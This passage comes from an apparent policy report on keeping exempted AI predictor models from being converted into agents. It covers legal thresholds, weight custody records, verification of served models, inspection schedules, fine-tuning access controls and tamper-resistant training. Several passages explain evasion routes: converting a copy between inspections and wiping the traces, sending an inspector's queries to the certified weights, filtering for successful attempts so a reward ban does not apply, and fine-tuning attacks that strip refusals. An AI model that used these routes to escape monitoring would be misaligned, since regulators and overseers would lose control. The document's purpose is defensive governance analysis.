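California's frontier model law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. This stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting training into stages. But the estimated conversion would add only 0.0024% to a total of 10²⁶, so it would change the status only of a model just below the threshold. A predictor already above the threshold is a frontier model both before and after conversion. Its developer must publish a report when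 releasing a substantially modified version, but large developers set out in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, the bill would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 12,500 times the number of operations estimated for the conversion. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 1047 would also have required developers to take steps against downstream misuse, whereas SB 53 does not make them liable for it.

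New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed this clause and adopted California's definition almost word for word, effective 1 January 2027. The new definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention distillation.

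Even the original clause would not have covered a cheap conversion. Its $5 million minimum was about 300 times the estimated $16,600 cost of the reinforcement-learning run, and the *s1* training cost far less than that. The clause also defined distillation as supervised learning that gives a smaller model similar or equivalent capabilities, which excludes a student model trained by reinforcement learning on the predictor's scores.

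The federal government has also tried to control weights directly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which restricted exports of unpublished weights from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

None of these rules depends on whether a model is an agent, though some mention autonomy. California and New York include cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight among the catastrophic risks that large developers must assess. Annex XIII of the EU Act lists a model's level of autonomy among the factors the Commission considers when designating a model as a systemic risk. A regulator of predictors could borrow procedures from these laws, such as the duty to notify again, but would have to write its own test for agency.

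### Four modifications under each rule

Suppose a predictor has 30 billion active parameters and its original training took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its owner or a customer makes one of these changes:

- Compression. An engineer stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model runs on fewer chips. This takes little or no training.
- Newer data. The owner continues the original kind of training on 500 billion tokens of recent data, which takes 9 × 10²² FLOP.
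- Medical vocabulary. A hospital fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of clinical notes and journal articles, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
- Computer tasks. An engineer uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for completing tasks on a computer, such as repairing a program. This is the estimated conversion, at 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The table shows what would happen to the exemption under each rule, with two versions of the compute limit.

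| Rule | Compression | Newer data | Medical vocabulary | Computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the weights ends it | Ends | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| More than 10²² FLOP of later training ends it | Continues | Ends | Continues | Continues |
| More than a third of the original computation ends it | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| A forbidden objective ends it | Continues | Continues | Continues | Ends |
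| Derivatives inherit the duties | Continues, with duties | Continues, with duties | Continues, with duties | Continues, with duties, unless one of them forbids the training |

Only the objective rule separates the conversion from the other three changes. A lower compute limit would not separate them, because the conversion takes more computation than the medical tuning but far less than the update. Any limit low enough to cover the conversion also covers the update. The MIRI limits wrongly restrict the update more than the conversion. The update needs written approval from both countries' inspectors and comes within 10% of the limit at which post-training is banned, while the conversion doesn't need to be reported.

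The any-change rule handles the conversion correctly only if the engineer alters the original file rather than adding an adapter. Inheritance covers the adapter, but it only determines who has the duties, so it stops the conversion only if those duties include a ban on training for outcomes.

The objective rule also has difficult cases. Some compression methods train the smaller version to reproduce the original's answers. The exemption could continue because that target is fixed, but inspectors should repeat their tests, since rounding could change the small differences in probability that the guardrail depends on. An owner who trains the model on newer data has to extend the safety argument to the old weights. Recent data may also contain many more records of AI agents at work, and a model that learns to continue those records directly is learning to act like an agent.

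If the hospital trains the model on all its notes, including those about patients who died, the outcomes are evidence about medicine and the exemption continues. The exemption should end if the hospital trains the model to imitate only the notes of doctors whose patients recovered, or if it tries several tuned versions on its wards and keeps the one whose patients do best. A compute limit would treat all three cases alike.

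### A list of permitted changes

Combining the rules would work better than using any one alone. By default, the exemption would not cover a version with altered weights or one that runs with added trained weights. A list would then define the permitted changes by their objectives. It might include compression meant only to reproduce the original model's answers, and further training on a fixed dataset that inspectors have reviewed. Every permitted version would be subject to the same conditions, so any further change would also have to be on the list.

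The amount of computation would still be useful for deciding how much evidence a company must supply. A short declaration and a new round of tests might be enough for compression, while the update with 9 × 10²² FLOP would require a full training transcript. But the company should supply evidence about the objective of even a very small run, because a small run can be enough to convert a model into an agent.

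The MIRI draft already includes parts of this arrangement. It lets the technical body approve small changes to a training procedure in advance and keeps a list of allowed techniques for larger runs. The main advantage of listing permitted changes rather than forbidden ones is that mistakes do less harm. If the regulator leaves a harmless change off a list of permitted changes, a company has to wait, whereas leaving a dangerous change off a list of forbidden ones means someone can lawfully build an agent.

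Waiting could still be a real problem, especially for a hospital that needs a correction quickly or a small laboratory with a new compression method. For its own approvals, the treaty version that accompanies the book treats 30 days without a response as consent, unless the agency asks for more time. That would be reasonable for compression, which inspectors can check afterwards by testing the model, but it would be a poor rule for training that uses rewards, since a busy office could approve a conversion by not responding in time.

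The regulator also has to decide whether converting one copy of a model ends the exemption for the original. If a customer converts a copy, ending the original's exemption would punish every other customer and give the company a reason to hide the breach. But if only the converted copy loses its exemption, a company risks very little by secretly converting its own predictor. One solution is to end the copy's exemption at once and let the company keep the original's if it reports the conversion promptly and had no part in it. A company that carried out or concealed the conversion would lose both exemptions.

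## Tracking the weights from training to deployment

If a converted copy loses its exemption while the original keeps its own, the regulator has to know which copies exist, who holds them and what the holders have done to them. A chain of custody is an unbroken record of these facts. Suppose a company finishes training an exempted predictor and keeps one copy. It sends another to a cloud provider, which will answer customers' queries, and a third to a hospital, which will compress it to run on fewer chips. The custody procedure would go as follows:

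1. Fingerprint the weights. As soon as training ends, inspectors compute a cryptographic hash of every file.
2. Sign the record. The company and the regulator both sign a document that contains the hashes, the conditions of the exemption and a reference to the proof of training.
3. Register the copies. Each of the three copies gets an entry with its location and the person responsible for it.
4. Log transfers and transformations. A holder reports a transfer before making it. When the hospital compresses its copy, it signs a record that links the old hash to the new one.
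5. Check the running service. Inspectors test whether the cloud provider answers queries with the certified weights and nothing else.
6. Confirm deletion. When a holder retires a copy, inspectors watch the destruction of the drives, or of the only key that decrypts them, and then close the entry.

Free software already handles hashing and signing. The later steps depend on research prototypes, inspectors' visits and, in places, the holder's honesty.

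### Hashes and signatures

A typical hash is 256 bits long, whatever the size of the file, and nobody has published a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A match is therefore very strong evidence that two files are identical. It doesn't show how the model was trained or what it does, so the signed record has to refer to separate evidence of both. It also doesn't show how many copies exist, because they all have the same hash, so the register needs a separate identifier for each copy, such as the serial number of the drive.

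A signature connects a hash to a person or organisation. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released the first full version of a signing tool for models in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library and command-line program that work with models of any format or size. A user verifies a model by supplying the files, the signature and the identity of the expected signer, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. OpenSSF says signing is needed because the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that deploys it. The cloud provider in the example is in this position.

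A valid signature shows only that the signer approved the file. An engineer who converts a copy of the model can sign the result with a valid key, so services should accept only files that the regulator has signed. The regulator's signature still passes verification after an exemption ends, so a service has to check both the signature and the model's current status in the register before loading it.

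Standards for the rest of the record are less settled. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists claims that a developer could sign and attach to a model's hash, including claims about the datasets, training code, software versions, random seeds and type of chip. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) is another step towards tamper-proof records for models. These formats could hold the facts a regulator needs, but somebody still has to check that they are true.

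### Recording permitted changes

Compressing the hospital's copy of the model changes its hash, but so would training it to act as an agent, and inspectors can't tell from the hashes which was done. The hospital's signature on the file wouldn't prove that it was only compressed, because the hospital could also sign a converted model. Inspectors need to repeat the compression from the certified weights and check that the result matches the hospital's file bit for bit.

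Current practice rarely allows this. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of compressed models in GGUF, a popular file format, on the sharing site Hugging Face. Two contained no model file, and none of the other 198 included enough information about the compression for an outsider to repeat it. The source weights and calibration data were available for 148, but nobody had recorded the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to make the compression program. These details affect how the program rounds numbers, and different rounding can change the stored weights.

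The problem looks fixable. In four of the collections, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published descriptions. After they supplied the missing arithmetic setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the network, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested, and it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.06%. A regulator could require that setting, along with a signed record of these items:

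- the hash of the certified weights
- the compression recipe and the software build
- the calibration data, which Liu and Tsai could not regenerate exactly and which the hospital must therefore keep
- the tokenizer and other files that accompany the weights
- the hash of the compressed file

A looser check would accept any file close enough to the expected one. A draft standard for model records at the Internet Engineering Task Force includes error tolerances of this kind. But Liu and Tsai found that small random edits to as many as 0.2% of the weights (60 million in a model with 30 billion) could pass as ordinary rounding differences, and that their statistical test did not detect a targeted edit to one part of the model. Exact reproduction leaves no such margin, but it can't reveal tampering with the source weights, because even an honestly performed compression will carry the tampering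 into the new file and inspectors will reproduce it. The first entry in the record therefore has to be the hash that inspectors took when training ended.

An adapter doesn't change the base file's hash, so the check has to cover everything the serving program loads, including adapters, replacement output layers and configuration files. For a Scientist AI system, it also has to cover the scaffold that contains the guardrail. The program can hash each file during loading and compare the list of hashes with the register. A dishonest operator could change the program to report the right hashes while loading something else, which is a reason to have secure chips sign the list or to test the service from outside.

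Hashes also can't show that a model is related to the certified one. *Atlas* (2025), a proposed system for model records, suggests adding model fingerprints that survive fine-tuning, but lists this as future work. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tests whether one model descends from another. The test needs both sets of weights, so inspectors could use it on an undeclared file found on a company's server but not on a service they can only query.

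### Checking what a service runs

The simplest outside test is to send the same query to the service and to a certified copy and compare the answers. This is hard with a language model because the same weights can give different answers to the same query. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one model, with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different answers. Servers group requests differently from moment to moment, which changes the order in which the chips add numbers and therefore the rounding. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that an auditor using different hardware can therefore get a different answer than an honest provider does.

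One solution is to remove the variation between runs. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service in which every honest rerun produces identical bytes, so a single mismatch reveals a fault. Operators have to use exact driver and software versions and turn off automatic tuning, among other restrictions. A regulator could impose these conditions on a few licensed providers of a predictor, but they would be awkward for a company that uses several kinds of chip.

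Karvonen and colleagues instead measure whether the differences are larger than rounding can explain. Language models usually pick each token at random, but the random numbers come from a seed. An inspector who knows the seed can calculate which token the certified model should have picked. In their experiments, an honest provider's token matched the inspector's more than 98% of the time. When the tokens differ, the method scores how strongly the certified model favored the inspector's token over the provider's, and averages the scores over many tokens.

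In tests on models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, the Token-DiFR method detected 4-bit compression within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation of faulty services from honest ones, and 0.5 means guessing. Lower precision in the model's working memory, a subtler fault, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the standard score missed the smallest faults when the inspector had to allow for several kinds of chip. The provider's only extra work is sharing the seed, and the inspector can process a finished answer faster than the provider wrote it.

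A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares small summaries of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. The provider has to send the summaries, which took less than one byte per token in easy cases and about seven in a hard one. This method is better at catching a provider who wants to save money than one who wants to run an agent. A provider could write an answer with any model, run the certified model over the finished text, and submit genuine summaries. Running both models removes the savings from using a cheaper one, but a provider serving a converted predictor may be willing to pay for both. Token-DiFR can detect this because the text itself has to match what the certified model would have written.

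The main experiments in *DiFR* did not include a fine-tuned copy or an adapter. A converted model may answer ordinary questions almost as the original does and differ only when it has a task and tools, so inspectors would need to sample those sessions too. They should also draw samples from saved customer traffic, because an operator who recognises an inspector's query can send it to the certified copy. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) requires, among other things, that such audits keep working when the provider takes countermeasures. Checking saved traffic reduces privacy, which is a particular concern for a hospital.

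If the operator won't share seeds, inspectors can examine only the text of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, estimates how surprising each answer would be if it came from the declared model. It adjusts for settings that affect all answers, such as temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, and then counts the answers that are still very unusual. An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on one chip. When a provider secretly sent 10% of requests to a different model, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test setups.

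With typical user settings, the test never detected a 10% substitution by the previous version of the same model, served by the model's own developer, even with 400 requests. This failure matters for an exemption because a lightly fine-tuned copy could be at least as close to its original as one release is to the next. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest services. At 6.9%, monthly audits of a service would have about a 58% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year, so a failed audit should lead to a closer inspection rather than end the exemption.

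Zero-knowledge proofs would give much firmer evidence, but they are slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At one step per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, slightly longer than the estimated time for the conversion.

A predictor that returns a probability is easier to check because it involves no random sampling. An inspector can put the same question to a certified copy and compare the two probabilities, allowing for small rounding differences. None of these tests would detect a certified predictor that somebody has placed in a goal-seeking loop, because its weights still match the declared ones.

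### The nuclear comparison

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long tracked dangerous material with legitimate uses. Its inspectors verify that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful work. After measuring a container, they seal it or point a camera at it so that they can trust the measurement later without repeating it. The 2022 edition of the agency's *Safeguards Glossary* calls this continuity of knowledge. Some seals use a loop of optical fibre and a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening. A broken seal doesn't prove that anyone removed material, so inspectors measure again to find out.

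A tamper-evident log on each machine that stores a registered copy of the weights would serve as the equivalent of a seal. The log would record every time somebody read the file and every training job the machine ran. Inspectors could then check what was done with the weights in the weeks between visits as well as on the day of a visit.

The IAEA can also exempt material at a country's request, such as gram quantities used in the sensors of instruments. If the country later wants to process the exempted material, or store it together with safeguarded material, the IAEA has to reapply safeguards, a step it calls de-exemption. Some exempted material stays on record in the meantime, and countries that have accepted the agency's additional protocol report its quantity, use and location. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear sites, forbids a facility to export exempted material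 until the commission confirms that safeguards apply again (*§ 75.27 Requirements for facilities, locations, and nuclear material outside facilities*).

This arrangement is useful because the controls return before the use changes, so nobody has to discover the change first. A predictor's exemption could work the same way. The company would keep the weights on the register throughout, and it would have to wait for the regulator to confirm that the full rules apply before starting any training outside the permitted list.

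The IAEA also bases its inspection schedule on conversion time, which for nuclear material is the time needed to turn it into metal parts for a bomb. The estimate assumes that the necessary plants exist and that somebody has tested the process, much as the 17-day estimate for a predictor assumes that the tasks and tools are ready. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary states that detection time should roughly match conversion time, and gives these goals for countries where the agency has not ruled out undeclared material:

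| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The detection goal only loosely matches the conversion time for the most dangerous material. A country could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days, almost three weeks before the detection deadline. It would then have to assemble the device, which the ten-day estimate excludes, whereas a converted predictor is ready to run when training stops.

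### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear accounting works because removing material leaves less behind. The IAEA calculates material unaccounted for as

starting inventory + additions − removals − final inventory.

For separate items such as fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and anything else calls for an investigation. For model weights, the calculation can reveal a missing drive but not an extra copy somewhere else. Suppose the register for a predictor begins the month with three copies, the company adds one and deletes one, and inspectors find three at the end. The result is 3 + 1 − 1 − 3 = 0. If an engineer has also copied the weights to a private drive, the result is still zero, because inspectors still find three registered copies with the correct hashes.

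A gap in the log for a set of weights is more serious than a broken seal on a container of plutonium. If a seal breaks, inspectors can weigh the plutonium to restore their confidence. After a gap in the log, they can hash the weights file again, but a match only shows that the file is unchanged. Somebody may have copied it during the gap, and no later inspection of the original can rule that out.

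Unlike plutonium, model weights also can't be safely exempted in small quantities. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which someone might make a bomb, so it can safely exempt a few grams. But one copy of a predictor is enough to make any number of agents.

Deleting model weights has no good nuclear equivalent. The IAEA can end safeguards on nuclear material when a country has used it up, diluted it beyond use or made it practically irrecoverable. With model weights, inspectors can confirm that a registered drive was destroyed, but they can't rule out a backup. Nuclear work also tends to leave traces that inspectors can later detect by swabbing surfaces, while an engineer can erase a converted model and its training records in minutes.

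### How often to inspect

Suppose inspectors visit every 30 days, and an engineer at the company needs 17 days to convert a copy of the model on sixteen H100 chips. If the engineer starts just after a visit, the agent is ready on day 17 and can run for up to 13 days before the inspectors return. On day 29 the engineer moves the converted file to a private drive and wipes the machine. The next day the inspectors find the certified weights, a matching hash and the right number of copies. An engineer who started on a random day would still finish before the next visit 43% of the time.

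Inspectors can stop the conversion in time only if the interval between visits, plus the time needed to analyse the evidence and act on it, is no longer than the conversion time. If analysis and action take three days, inspectors have to come at least every 14 days. They also have to find the evidence when they arrive, and an engineer who knows the date can pause the training, hide the partly trained copy and resume the next day.

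Random inspections make it harder to falsify records. At some nuclear fuel plants, the IAEA requires operators to submit operating data almost as soon as it is generated, then inspects at short notice on random dates, so operators must commit to a record before they know whether anyone will check it. The IAEA can make some visits unannounced, but it ordinarily gives plutonium facilities at least 24 hours' notice, which would be too long for model weights.

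The table shows the chance that at least one random visit falls within a conversion, if a visit is equally likely at any moment and adding chips speeds up the training in proportion. The middle column also applies to sixteen chips used four times as efficiently.

| Average time between visits | 16 chips (17 days) | 64 chips (4.3 days) | 1,000 chips (7 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 43% | 13% | 1% |
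| 14 days | 70% | 26% | 2% |
| 7 days | 91% | 46% | 4% |
| 1 day | Nearly 100% | 99% | 24% |

The IAEA counts a 90% chance of detection as high. Inspectors would have to visit about once every seven days on average to have that chance of detecting a 17-day conversion. Weekly random visits are therefore a reasonable starting point for a holder with sixteen chips, if inspectors can recognise a conversion. The regulator should set the interval from the number of chips each holder can use, and shorten it when a more accurate predictor or a better training method reduces the conversion time.

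Visits alone don't work against a holder with a thousand chips. The regulator also needs the holder's machines to send their logs automatically, as some IAEA equipment does, and software to flag any unapproved training within an hour or two. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the first step in monitoring chips is to establish whether they are running existing models or training new ones, and the logs would have to record this too. The treaty requires monitoring only for larger clusters, so the exemption would have to extend it to every machine that holds a registered copy, even one with sixteen chips or fewer.

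With reliable logs, inspectors who visit monthly would still discover the engineer's conversion, but up to 13 days after the agent was ready. Inspectors who read the logs every day would discover it on the first or second day of training. If the engineer instead copies the weights to rented chips elsewhere, neither the visits nor the training logs will show the conversion. The only evidence at the company may be a single log entry recording that somebody read the whole weights file, so inspectors should treat every unexplained read as a possible new copy.

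## Limiting fine-tuning access and building models that resist it

If a company keeps its predictor's weights on its own machines, inspectors have fewer copies to track. Customers can still query the model, and the company can let them fine-tune their own versions, so it has to decide how much control to give them. A developer can also try to train a predictor so that it is harder for anyone who later obtains the weights to convert it into an agent.

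### Five levels of access

The host is the organisation whose machines run the model, either the developer or a cloud provider. The table lists what a host can offer its customers, from least to most access. Each level also allows the routes in the rows above it.

| Access | Routes to an agent | What the host can see |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Distillation, or placing the predictor in a goal-seeking loop | Queries and answers |
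| Hosted fine-tuning with approved objectives | Any conversion that the host approves by mistake | The data, the objective, the computation and the tuned model |
| Hosted fine-tuning on any data | Supervised training on records of agents at work | The same, but the host doesn't review the purpose beforehand |
| Hosted reinforcement learning with the customer's own reward | Training on outcomes, without any records of agents | The attempts and their scores, and the reward code if the host runs it |
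| Downloadable weights | Every route | Nothing after the download |

Reinforcement learning requires less from the customer than supervised fine-tuning does, because it needs only tasks and a way to score the attempts. But according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the method can't help a model with a 0% success rate at a task.

The largest step in access is from letting customers fine-tune a model on the host's machines to letting them download its weights. While a tuned model stays on those machines, the host can inspect it, stop running it and delete it. The host can also keep the rest of the system in place. With a Scientist AI Predictor, for example, it can fix the output layer so that every tuned version still returns a probability, and keep the guardrail between the model and the customer. Someone who downloads the weights can avoid both restrictions.

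### What a host can check

A host can start by verifying the customer's identity. To use OpenAI's reinforcement-learning service, an organisation had to upload pictures of a member's ID and face. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* describes the process as fast and the approval as immediate. Such a check links a job to a person, which helps after a breach, but it doesn't reveal what the person intends to build. For an exempted predictor, the host could also require customers to name their organisation, state their purpose and sign a promise not to train an agent.

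The host also sees the whole training file. Inspectors could read a file of a thousand examples in full, and software could sort a larger one. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) explains the limits of screening examples one at a time, so the host also needs other checks.

One of these is to examine the loss or reward function. During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores each answer. OpenAI offered graders that could compare the answer with a reference text, get a score from another model, or run the customer's Python code. The host can read all of these before training starts. An exact comparison with a fixed answer key might be acceptable for an exempted predictor, but code that lets the model act on a server and then checks whether the server is running should end the exemption. If the customer computes the scores elsewhere and sends only the numbers, the host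 can't tell which kind of scoring was used, so it should accept only reward functions that run on its own machines.

The host can easily measure total computation, because it owns the chips and often bills for their use. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* gives the launch price of OpenAI's service as $100 per hour of training. The host should track the total for each tuned model as well as for each account. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* states that a customer can start a new job from a previously tuned model, so a large conversion could be done as a series of small jobs. Opening more accounts would help a converter much less than it helps a distiller, because each new account starts again from the original predictor.

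The conversion estimated earlier would use about 13 times as much total computation as the hospital's medical tuning, and a total that large is a good reason to look more closely. But a small total proves little, since the *LIMI* experiment redirected an existing agent with far less computation.

Finally, the host can test the tuned model before releasing it by giving it and the original the same tasks, with the same tools, in an isolated environment. If the original completes 2 tasks out of 100 and the tuned version completes 30, the training has produced a much better agent, whatever purpose the customer stated. Some of the tasks should come from the customer's field, because general tests can miss a narrow skill.

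### What commercial services allowed in 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and on 2 July it excluded those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027. Their tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models, which it will do for GPT-4.1 on 14 January.

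OpenAI, a large host, combined these checks in its fine-tuning service. It screened each training file automatically and accepted at most 50,000 examples for reinforcement learning, which it offered only on o4-mini. It then tested each tuned model in 13 categories of harmful content, such as harassment, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocked any model that failed too often. Models tuned with supervised fine-tuning went through the same tests.

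None of those categories measures whether a model pursues goals, and customers could reward a model for its tool calls. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI also kept the three checkpoints with the highest scores on the customer's grader. If the grader measured outcomes, choosing checkpoints this way would also favour outcomes, which consequence-invariance forbids. The example limit would not stop a conversion either, because 50,000 records of 10,000 tokens each come to 500 million tokens, and OpenAI reports improvements from as few as 50 to 100 examples in supervised training. These checks suit a company that wants to keep harmful content out of its products, but a company hosting exempted predictors would need to add its own tests for agency.

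In April 2026, Microsoft was still offering reinforcement learning on o4-mini and had just added three models that could act as graders (Microsoft, 2026). Its checks resemble OpenAI's. According to its March 2025 documentation, Microsoft rejects a job if the training data contains too much hateful or violent material, and tests the tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

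The AI company Thinking Machines Lab gives customers far more control through its training service, Tinker. According to its documentation, Tinker has built-in objectives for supervised and reinforcement learning and accepts any differentiable loss function the customer writes. Under the company's *Service Terms of Use*, revised on 10 January 2026, customers may download the weights they have tuned from a list of open models. The company reserves the right to monitor what customers do but accepts no obligation to do so.

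Thinking Machines Lab's terms for its own models are stricter. Customers can't download the weights unless the company agrees in writing. The *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* let users of the free research service get answers from the models, but not train them or obtain their weights. When the company does release weights, its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* of 15 July 2026 applies to them and to modified versions. The policy prohibits uses such as creating cyberweapons and attacking power grids, but it has no clause against training an agent.

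Deleted records are another difficulty. Thinking Machines Lab promises to keep customers' data only as long as needed to run the service and comply with the law, and it may delete everything 30 days after a contract ends. This protects customers' privacy, but inspectors might need a training file a year later to find out how a tuned predictor became an agent. An exemption would have to require the host to keep the training files, reward code and tuned weights for a set period.

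### Why a ban on rewards is not enough

A host could refuse every fine-tuning job that uses a reward, but a customer can select for success before uploading anything. Suppose a model completes a task in 2% of its attempts. The customer could run 50,000 attempts and fine-tune the model on only the 1,000 or so that succeed. The training file would contain those successful attempts and no rewards.

Supervised training on the 1,000 surviving records gives a result close to that of reinforcement learning. It aims to nearly eliminate the failures without changing the relative probabilities of the successes, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty close to zero would do the same.

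The records can also come from other agents, as many did when Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned their coding agent without rewards. Even a commercial supervised fine-tuning service can teach part of an agent's skill. OpenAI tells customers that examples can train a model to make function calls more effectively.

The host therefore has to ask who or what produced the records and how the customer chose them. It can also ask for the discarded records, because the customer may have removed the failures from a file that shows none. But the host can't simply forbid records of actions, because these include hospital notes and law firm letters, and many honest customers would want to tune a predictor on them.

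With a Scientist AI Predictor, the host itself could contextualize the customer's data. A command in a server log would become the statement that an engineer typed that command, and the Predictor would learn to estimate how likely the statement was. The model would learn more about what engineers do without being trained to act like one. This is probably the most useful form of approved objective, because it lets customers add knowledge while the host controls what the training rewards. However, it depends on a contextualization method that Bengio and colleagues have not yet finished.

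### Training weights to resist tampering

None of these checks works once someone has the weights, so some researchers have tried to make the weights hard to retrain. They usually measure tamper resistance, which is the amount of further training a model can undergo before it regains a behaviour its developers removed.

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, an early attempt to build models that resist fine-tuning. During the developer's training, it simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack makes less progress. If this worked against attacks in general, a developer could release weights that nobody could easily adapt to a forbidden purpose.

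Independent tests were discouraging. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, five of which had added defences, against nine attacks meant to remove a model's refusal to help with harmful requests. They tried 40 settings for each attack on each model. Their main measure, StrongREJECT, rates how fully and convincingly a model complies with such requests on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted only attacks after which a model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model too damaged to be useful is less dangerous.

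Every model scored at least 0.74 under its most effective attack. An ordinary version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.88, and the version with TAR scored 0.76. This protection was modest, and the TAR version answered only about 18% of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the ordinary one. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it reduced the average score across malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on two others.

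Some defences did better against a weak attacker. An attack limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data raised the score of the undefended Qwen3-8B model to 0.56, but a tuned version of a defence called Booster held it to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, neither Booster nor a variant of TAR kept any model below 0.82. Larger models were no safer, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 examples.

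Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that found defences perform much worse in outside tests than developers report. Papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent testers have found that the best methods withstand several hundred. A regulator should therefore give little weight to a company's own tests of its predictor and ask outside testers to try many training settings.

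### Filtering knowledge out of the training data

Knowledge may be harder to add to a model that never learned it than to recover from one that learned it and was then trained to hide it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering the data in two stages. Software first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, and a small language model then selected which of those to remove. A stricter version removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main part of the training. The filtering took less than 1% of the training computation and caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

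The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models withstood this more than ten times better than models given safeguards after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid one of those safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much training in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips and about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or half a percent of the computation estimated for converting a predictor. They expect obtaining good data to be harder for an attacker, and note that the test questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Data would be a much smaller obstacle for someone converting a predictor into a coding agent, because training data for coding agents can already be downloaded.

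Two later experiments used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 7,000 times less computation. When they removed whole documents, the factor was only about 30. Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering the data of very large predictors. However, the factor of 7,000 measures how much worse the model became at medicine, not how much training would undo the filtering.

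Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured that directly. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, and every 50 steps they also trained the model to predict some of the removed documents worse. They then counted how much fine-tuning on medical articles a model needed before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. For models of about a billion parameters, the results were:

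| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after pretraining | 150,000 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression during pretraining was about 20 times as hard to undo as filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, from a factor of 3 at 113 million parameters. But undoing the suppression still took only 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, about a ten-thousandth of what the model saw in pretraining. One H100 at 10% utilization could do that much fine-tuning in about two minutes.

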